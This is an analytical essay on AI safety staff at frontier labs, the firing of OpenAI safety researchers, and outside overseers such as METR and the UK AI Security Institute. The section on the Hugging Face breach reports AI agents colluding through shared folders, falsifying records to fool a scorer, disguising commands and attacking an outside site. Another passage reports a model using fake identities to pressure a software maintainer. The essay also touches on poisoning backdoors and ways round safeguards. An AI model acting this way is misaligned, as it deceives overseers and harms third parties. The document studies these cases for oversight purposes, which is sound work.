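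Bengio conceded that people have real reasons to stay at the companies, where staff have vastly more information and resources than the public and could use them to do good. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that the chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors, but he rejected their two usual justifications for continuing: that the United States must get ahead of China, and that each company would use powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

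He suggested working instead for organisations without shareholders, including LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and that it lacked time and "people like you". The letter was therefore also openly a recruitment appeal, and a reader who agrees with Bengio about the danger might still doubt that LawZero is the best place to work on it.

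The disagreement depends on what a safety researcher would achieve in each place. Some safety work is useful even if it doesn't slow the race. An engineer who designs a better way to monitor AI agents, for example, may prevent an accident. If that engineer leaves, the company may hire someone less able or do less monitoring. One departure is also unlikely to slow a company down, whereas a few hundred at once might, so Bengio's advice makes more sense as a call for people to leave together than as advice to one person whose colleagues will stay.

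His letter does raise a problem that is easy to miss from inside a company. A researcher's belief that staying does good also protects their career, and Bengio's account of himself suggests that an intelligent person can hold such a belief for years without noticing this. The belief may still be true, but a researcher's sense of being useful is weak evidence for it, and a record of decisions they changed would be better.

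### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where Hubinger still worked as a safety executive. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade. According to AFP, he also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system smarter than people would obey its creators. He considered the risk from current models low.

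Hubinger's statement is hard to dismiss as marketing because it was awkward for a company preparing to go public. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, confirmed that Hubinger meant it and had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. The statement also shows that a senior employee could say something damaging in public without resigning first.

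It contains most of an argument for staying. If current models are fairly safe and the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, there is still time to work out a plan. The companies employ the people who will need the plan and have the models most like those future systems. But the admission that no plan exists is also Coxon's reason for leaving. The two men seem to have agreed about much of the danger and disagreed about whether working inside would reduce it.

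Other reasons for staying are second-hand, reported by people who have left. Benton described colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Coxon described more resigned colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. In 1969 a physicist who had left Lincoln Laboratory said much the same about colleagues who were building a missile defence they didn't believe in.

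The replacement argument works only if the replacement would be worse. If an equally careful person would take the job, staying achieves little, and the researcher could go somewhere that has trouble hiring. The argument is therefore stronger for safety staff with rare skills than for someone like Coxon, whose pretraining work many other engineers could presumably do. It can also justify almost anything, since nearly every employee of a large organisation could name someone worse who might take over.

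In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, 1,171 current employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

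The number of signatures makes it implausible that only a few unhappy people are worried. But this was not a survey, and nobody knows how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. Signing alongside one's own chief scientist also carries little risk. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown, so a capability researcher could sign and return to the same project. Company leaders also have a competitive reason to support a limit on everybody, because they would not have to slow down while their rivals carried on.

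Insiders can sometimes spot a problem before anyone outside could. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from The New York Times, so it is some distance from the original conversation. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

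If the account is right, the two employees knew what was wrong and the company was able to fix it, but the employees had no power to make anyone do so. Better monitoring in the spring might have prevented the breach. The case supports the view that safety staff should work close to the models, and that they also need an ally who can stop a test.

OpenAI's own reorganisation raised the same issue. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, argued for putting safety inside the research division so that safety staff would take part in decisions about a model from the start, rather than only in a final check before launch. According to The Next Web, critics argue that a safety team reporting inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Both effects are likely, because early involvement gives safety staff more chances to be heard, while a separate line of command makes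 them harder to overrule.

Some people join AI companies for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Rowan Zellers writes in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that he turned down every academic offer because he thought OpenAI was the best place to pursue the work he was passionate about, and because he and his partner liked San Francisco. Aghion and colleagues assume in their model that universities give scientists more freedom than firms do. Zellers is only one researcher, and not a safety specialist, but his choice suggests that in AI the freedom to choose a project may matter less than having the equipment to carry it out.

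### Why some academics decline to join

Bharat Chandar, who wrote *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* with Frazier, has seen friends and colleagues leave academic posts for the companies, including some posts at Stanford and Texas, the two writers' own universities. Chandar and Frazier call the place where expertise is now gathering the "Silicon Tower", and they begin with what people inside it know that outsiders don't. Company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can buy. By OpenAI's figures, AI agents do about three days' worth of work for each day a typical researcher there works.

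Chandar and Frazier argue that people who can use AI in this way will become more productive, richer and more powerful. Each academic who joins them may gain, but society is left with fewer people who understand the technology and don't depend on a company for their income. A legislator drafting a law, for example, needs an adviser who can tell when a company's technical objection is a pretext. Professors aren't paid extra to be available for this, so they won't take it into account when they choose where to work.

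This argument has the same form as the one about replacement inside companies. One professor's departure makes little difference if many others remain, and few of the computing academics who leave their departments go to companies. Chandar and Frazier were describing elite universities, where company offers are probably more common. They had also already made their choice, and people who turn down well-paid jobs have a motive to believe they did so for the public good.

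Their own figures show the disadvantage of declining to work at a company. An academic who stays outside works with models that are months old, and may give advice that suits those models but not the current ones. Someone who spends a few years at a company and then leaves could advise a regulator better than someone who never went, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. Benton took roughly this route when he went to METR. But it works only if people leave, and high salaries make that less likely.

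Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that both nonprofits and companies have taken over safety research from universities, because they have more resources and can move faster. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, advises universities against responding with higher salaries, even if the money could come from the billionaires who also fund the technology industry. Pay within universities is already becoming more unequal, and such donors would bring their own interests. The essay suggests that AI tools could instead help junior researchers who have few resources.

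### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. They were accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

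OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

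Each of the three gave a different account of what they had heard from the company:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he pointed out, was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it.
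- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

The safety team members fired by OpenAI published a joint four-page letter on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations.

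One reading is that OpenAI punished a breach of confidence. A company that lets outsiders examine its internal records has to control what information they pass on, especially if the records describe security weaknesses. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check afterwards what anyone shared. Pentagon research centres get confidential data from companies on similar terms, and they would lose access if their staff passed it on as they saw fit.

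The other reading is that OpenAI restricted contact with the people best able to criticise it. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, which had examined the Hugging Face records alongside METR with OpenAI's permission. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with outsiders, and that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from what he sent. Disappearing messages are also a common privacy setting. Wang warned that staff would now conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

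The public evidence doesn't settle whether the three broke a rule. The readings might each be right about a different person, since Wang's case concerned an inbox and the other two concerned outside contacts. OpenAI might be justified in not publishing details, because describing a leak can disclose the information again. But it could still have given the researchers its reasons in writing, which Korbak said it did not do.

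Even if OpenAI was right on the facts, the vagueness matters because an access agreement depends on insiders being willing to answer questions. Staff who don't know what they are allowed to share will tend to share much less than they could. An engineer who could legitimately explain a confusing log file to METR may decide that it is safer not to reply, and METR will then learn less than OpenAI has officially agreed to show it.

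Before dismissing a tenured professor, a university normally has to state its charges and let the professor answer them. None of the three researchers seems to have had that protection. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom and why that was a fireable offence, and requested answers by 13 November. Companies are not obliged to answer letters from individual members of Congress.

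The dismissals also affect how much readers can rely on the rest of this testimony. If OpenAI employees have become afraid to speak, as the three believe, most public accounts of the company will come from people who have left. Readers will hear in detail why people leave, but will hear why others stay mainly from company spokespeople or, as with Benton's colleagues, from former staff.

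## Independent and public AI organisations as case studies

Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been helping outsiders examine the company. What outsiders can achieve depends on who funds them, what they are allowed to see and publish, and what they have the power to stop. These conditions differ widely across five organisations: OpenAI, which began as a charity, the evaluator METR, Yoshua Bengio's institute LawZero, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Because all five are prominent, they are better evidence of what an arrangement makes possible than of how such organisations usually turn out.

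### OpenAI's changes of legal form

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They thought researchers without shareholders could publish openly and work for everyone's benefit. Backers pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account the nonprofit received about $130 million in donations.

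In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and salaries. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first investors, and any profit above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors.

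The board used that control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors may have been wrong about Altman, and they explained their decision badly. They had full legal authority over the company, but could not use it against the staff and the main investor together.

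In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company, arguing that investors who could supply the capital it now needed wanted ordinary shares. Former employees and charities objected. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

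After the deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. Selling new shares lowers these percentages but doesn't weaken the Foundation's control, which comes from a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general also obtained terms on safety. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's.

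On paper this is strong oversight, because the committee can both see inside the company and stop a product. It is weaker on independence. The other three members also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, and nearly all the Foundation's wealth was in the company's shares. If a delayed launch cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper. The committee's best-known power also applies to releases, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. To prevent a similar breach, the committee would have to hear about a weakness in the company's monitoring while the test was still being planned.

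### METR's money and the terms of its access

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and also reports a small contract from the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

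METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so no AI company can cut METR's budget. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot, and each company decides what METR may examine on its premises.

In February 2026, METR began a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey showed little, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

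Anthropic published another risk report in August. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. But when a company can veto a review, readers have to wonder whether other reviews were never published.

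In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

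### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious study so far, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. A faster pace leaves outsiders less time with each generation of models.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The information Anthropic shared included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that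 Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. That number had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

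Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 but called that guess very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows how far people's sense of their own productivity can be from the pace of the whole company.

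In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and state which findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

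Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a precise account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals, and safety would suffer if they all sped up. But a company could use the same argument to keep almost anything private. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which METR itself considered far from ideal. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the full evidence, which would at least put it before people Anthropic did not choose.

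Anthropic also cancelled part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This part would have checked how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety research. Nobody outside the company can say whether the figures would have been embarrassing, but they would have been the most direct evidence available on whether commercial pressure leaves safety teams short of computing power, as economic theory predicts.

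METR disclosed two pressures on its judgment. Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic reported a large speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less firm in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

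The difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the review team, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed it.

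On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests outside scrutiny had some effect, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same view anyway.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

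METR's work at OpenAI was shorter and more like an accident investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited the investigators back twice to clarify how it had put the data together and to give them a fuller set. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

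The investigators explained the breach in much more detail than the first news reports did. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the supposed weakness could not be exploited. The agents were meant to be isolated, but they all installed software through the same internal store, and some found they could leave each other messages in its folders. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

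Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They then came to believe that the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it, including replacing the target with a fake one and falsifying their own records. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade. In about 7% of the records examined, agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale.

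This is useful safety research that outsiders could not have done without the company's records. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, although they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the boundaries:

- it defined the period the investigators could study;
- the scope left out its own investigation, its planned fixes and a later break-in to its own systems by AI agents;
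- it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where the private version of the investigators' findings had more than 100.

Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. They acknowledged that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stood by their conclusions. METR has to consider whether companies will let it back in, much as the Pentagon's research centres had to consider whether sponsors would keep funding them.

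A later exercise covered some of what was left out. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but that METR had not verified this.

### Can METR act as a check?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too closely tied to the companies, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in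 a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

The published reviews are evidence against the charge of capture, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have told the public that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, or to have drawn attention to the redactions in November. The complaint about staff numbers is fair, since METR lists about 25 technical staff to cover several companies. The complaint about authority is also correct. A bank supervisor acts for an agency that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish, subject to redaction, or leave.

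Publishing does give METR some influence with people who have more power. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president gave a Senate subcommittee evidence on 30 September about the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. Senators could use that evidence to make law, but METR has no such power, and a company that disliked the testimony could invite a more lenient evaluator next time.

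### LawZero and the problem of time

Evaluators depend on the models companies choose to build. LawZero, which Bengio launched in June 2025, plans to build a different kind of model, called "Scientist AI", that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would develop explanations of what it observes and answer questions with probabilities.

One use would be as a guard for other companies' agents. If an agent proposed to delete some files, the guard would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the deletion if that probability exceeded a set limit, such as one in a thousand. Since the guard isn't pursuing a goal, it should have no incentive to misreport the risk. The idea depends on the probabilities being accurate in unfamiliar situations, where errors are hardest to spot, and on nobody turning the guard into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best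 achieve a goal.

LawZero started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Canada and Germany later committed more than $200 million, a large sum for a nonprofit and more than OpenAI received in donations in its early years. But Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost over $100 million, so LawZero could not afford many attempts at a frontier model.

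The bigger objection is that a new institute may be too slow. It needs to hire people, test an unproven method on small models and then scale it up, which could easily take several years. Mowshowitz notes that, by a simple extrapolation from METR's findings, AI would fully take over the work of improving AI in less than a year, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, the companies will have made the important decisions before LawZero has anything to offer them.

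The objection is weaker if LawZero doesn't have to build a frontier model alone. At the launch, Bengio said the first aim was to demonstrate the method and persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a full-sized version. A guard also doesn't need to match every skill of the agent it watches. It would still arrive too late if companies had already built their products around agents that a guard would slow down, and LawZero cannot make them install one.

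On the other questions, LawZero has more freedom than METR but less information. It owns its work, so it can choose what to research and publish what it thinks is safe. Its research does not give it inside knowledge of the companies, and its government funders will presumably want results they can cite at home.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own figures, has about £66 million a year. It pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants, which eases the pay problem that once pushed American military research out of government.

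In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious crime and national security, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Universities do most of the research on bias, so that work did not disappear. But the change shows that a minister can redirect a public institute, so public ownership protects a research agenda only as long as the government agrees with it.

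The institute has no legal power to demand a model or to block a release. Companies give it access voluntarily, often before launch. In late 2024 it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in this way, together with its American counterpart, and published the results. Its first report on general trends followed in December 2025, after it had tested more than 30 models. Among the findings:

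- models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with roughly a tenth two years earlier;
- its staff found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested;
- for two models released six months apart, the time needed to get past the safeguards on dangerous biology rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

The last two results together are more informative than a company's announcement that its safeguards have improved, because they show that the safeguards have improved but still fail against a determined expert.

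The institute also does research that companies have less reason to do. It and several universities ran experiments on nearly 77,000 people to test what makes chatbots politically persuasive, and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. It also showed, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be much harder for a large model. Anthropic helped publish this result even though it was uncomfortable for every developer, so research done with companies does not always flatter them.

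Testing powerful agents also carries risks for the tester. Bot Mutiny summarises an Anthropic disclosure that Claude Mythos 5, during one of the institute's tests, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A public body that runs frontier agents evidently needs someone to check its own safeguards.

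The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and they share these on the understanding that it will protect confidential details, which limits what it can publish. It also funds METR, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the partners in the £15 million alignment research fund it set up in 2025. None of this is improper, but few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them pay, employ or supply one another.

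### A university centre: Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Most of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field. The foundation gave the centre about $5.6 million at the start and, in 2021, a further $11.4 million over five years. A tenured professor can't lose his post because a donor is unhappy, but research students and postdocs depend on grants, so the centre still had reason to consider Open Philanthropy's priorities.

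Its best-known early work is theoretical. The off-switch game, published by Russell and his colleagues, asks whether a machine would let people switch it off. Let U be the value to the human of what the machine plans to do, which the machine doesn't know exactly. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value it expects. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the human decide. A human who understands the situation will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth

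E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worth less than the better of the other two options. Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to U being 10 and a 40% chance to U being −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does better by leaving the switch in human hands because it is uncertain about U. If it were sure that U was 10, waiting would gain nothing. The result also depends on the human judging correctly, and a machine that expected people to make mistakes often might prefer to act.

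That proof did not require a frontier model and had no obvious commercial use when it appeared. It is the kind of early, freely chosen idea that Aghion and colleagues expect universities to produce.

Russell, his former student Adam Gleave and others later showed that academics can find serious weaknesses in a strong AI system when they have access to it. They studied KataGo, a program that anyone can download and that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers trained a second program solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes, using less than a seventh of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it lost easily to amateurs. An amateur then learned its strategy and defeated KataGo without help from a computer. Outsiders would have found this weakness much harder to discover if KataGo's developers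 had kept the program private.

Centres like Russell's usually have to work with models they can download, rent or train themselves. They can publish whatever they like, but they can stop only their own projects. Their other main output is trained researchers. Anca Dragan, who worked on the centre's early papers, went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate at the centre, also joined Google DeepMind, while Gleave started a nonprofit, FAR.AI. The centre has therefore influenced companies partly through the researchers who left to join them.

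### What each body can see and stop

| Body | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Holds shares in the company | Company information that reaches its board and safety committee | Its own decision, with a duty to protect the company's secrets | Model releases, and it can replace the directors |
| METR | Donors, with free use of models | Whatever each company agrees to show | Its conclusions, with company redactions | Nothing |
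| LawZero | Donors, Canada and Germany | Its own models and public ones | Its own work | Nothing outside its own research |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Selected results | Nothing at a company |
| Berkeley centre | Grants, mostly from foundations | Mostly public models and its own | Its own work | Nothing outside its own research |

Only one body in the table can stop a frontier model, and it is also the only one whose wealth depends on sales of that model. METR and the UK institute know enough to recognise many dangers, but they would have to persuade others to act. Giving either of them the right to halt a test would greatly change its position, and would probably also make companies more careful about what they showed it.

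### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may add another kind of overseer. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

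The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Little is public about the auditors' powers. The known terms cover who must hire auditors and by when, but do not give the auditors a right to see particular records, publish without consent or halt a project. The words "or evaluators" may also let a company count an existing arrangement. Anthropic named three evaluators in October: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under its standard of independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Its choice of Accenture will show how strictly it applies the idea of independence, because the two formed a business partnership in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

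Financial auditors work from agreed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are discussing AI auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, but her employer is one of the few organisations with experience of auditing AI. Without a standard, an auditor can check a company only against the policy that company wrote, though this is still worth doing.

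The White House has set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on companies' internal controls. If this deadline and the one for choosing auditors both hold, companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are set.

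## How well the comparison with defence laboratories holds

In 1969 a university owned the laboratory, a government department paid for it and federal law determined who could read the secret results. An AI company today owns its researchers' laboratory, pays for it and decides who can read their results. The defence laboratories are mainly useful as evidence about institutions, because a research body can depend on its sponsor whatever it makes. They remain useful in this way even if Coral is right, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, that nuclear weapons are a counter-productive analogy and that the Human Genome Project, the public effort to map human DNA, is a better one.

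### The customer and the reason for secrecy

When Draper and SRI left their universities, they kept their military sponsors and continued their military work. A safety team that left an AI company would lose its sponsor, because the company both employs and funds it. The team would have to find donors, a government or customers to support it, and its agenda would probably change to suit them. The defence cases therefore understate how much separation could change an AI safety team's work, although they support the broader lesson that a laboratory's sponsor matters more than its owner.

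No single buyer has as much influence over an AI company as the Navy had over Draper. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem, because most customers and investors want a more capable model. The government is also a customer, and in August 2026 *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

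The comparison is weaker on secrecy. Officials classified weapons research under federal law, so a university could identify the secret contracts and refuse them, as Stanford did. AI companies choose what to keep secret and can disclose it whenever they like. A court or legislature can also order them to hand over records without giving anybody a security clearance. AI research should therefore be easier to open to outside inspection than missile guidance was. A campus ban on secret work would achieve little, since most secret AI research happens off campus.

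The difference may be shrinking. Tucker also reported that the White House and the companies were working on safety measures in secret. If governments start to classify the results of safety tests, AI researchers outside the companies will be unable to see them, like a physicist without a clearance in 1969. Companies already keep information secret for a mix of safety and commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

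### Cost, origins and what happens when one institution stops

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory spent about $53 million in 1967, or roughly half a billion dollars at today's prices, and MIT could run a laboratory on that scale only because the government paid. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European public laboratory for advanced AI would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, more than twenty times as much per year. The cost of frontier AI therefore strengthens one lesson from MIT, that a university can't redirect expensive research unless it finds a sponsor of matching size. That cost matters much less for safety research, since many safety experiments are cheap.

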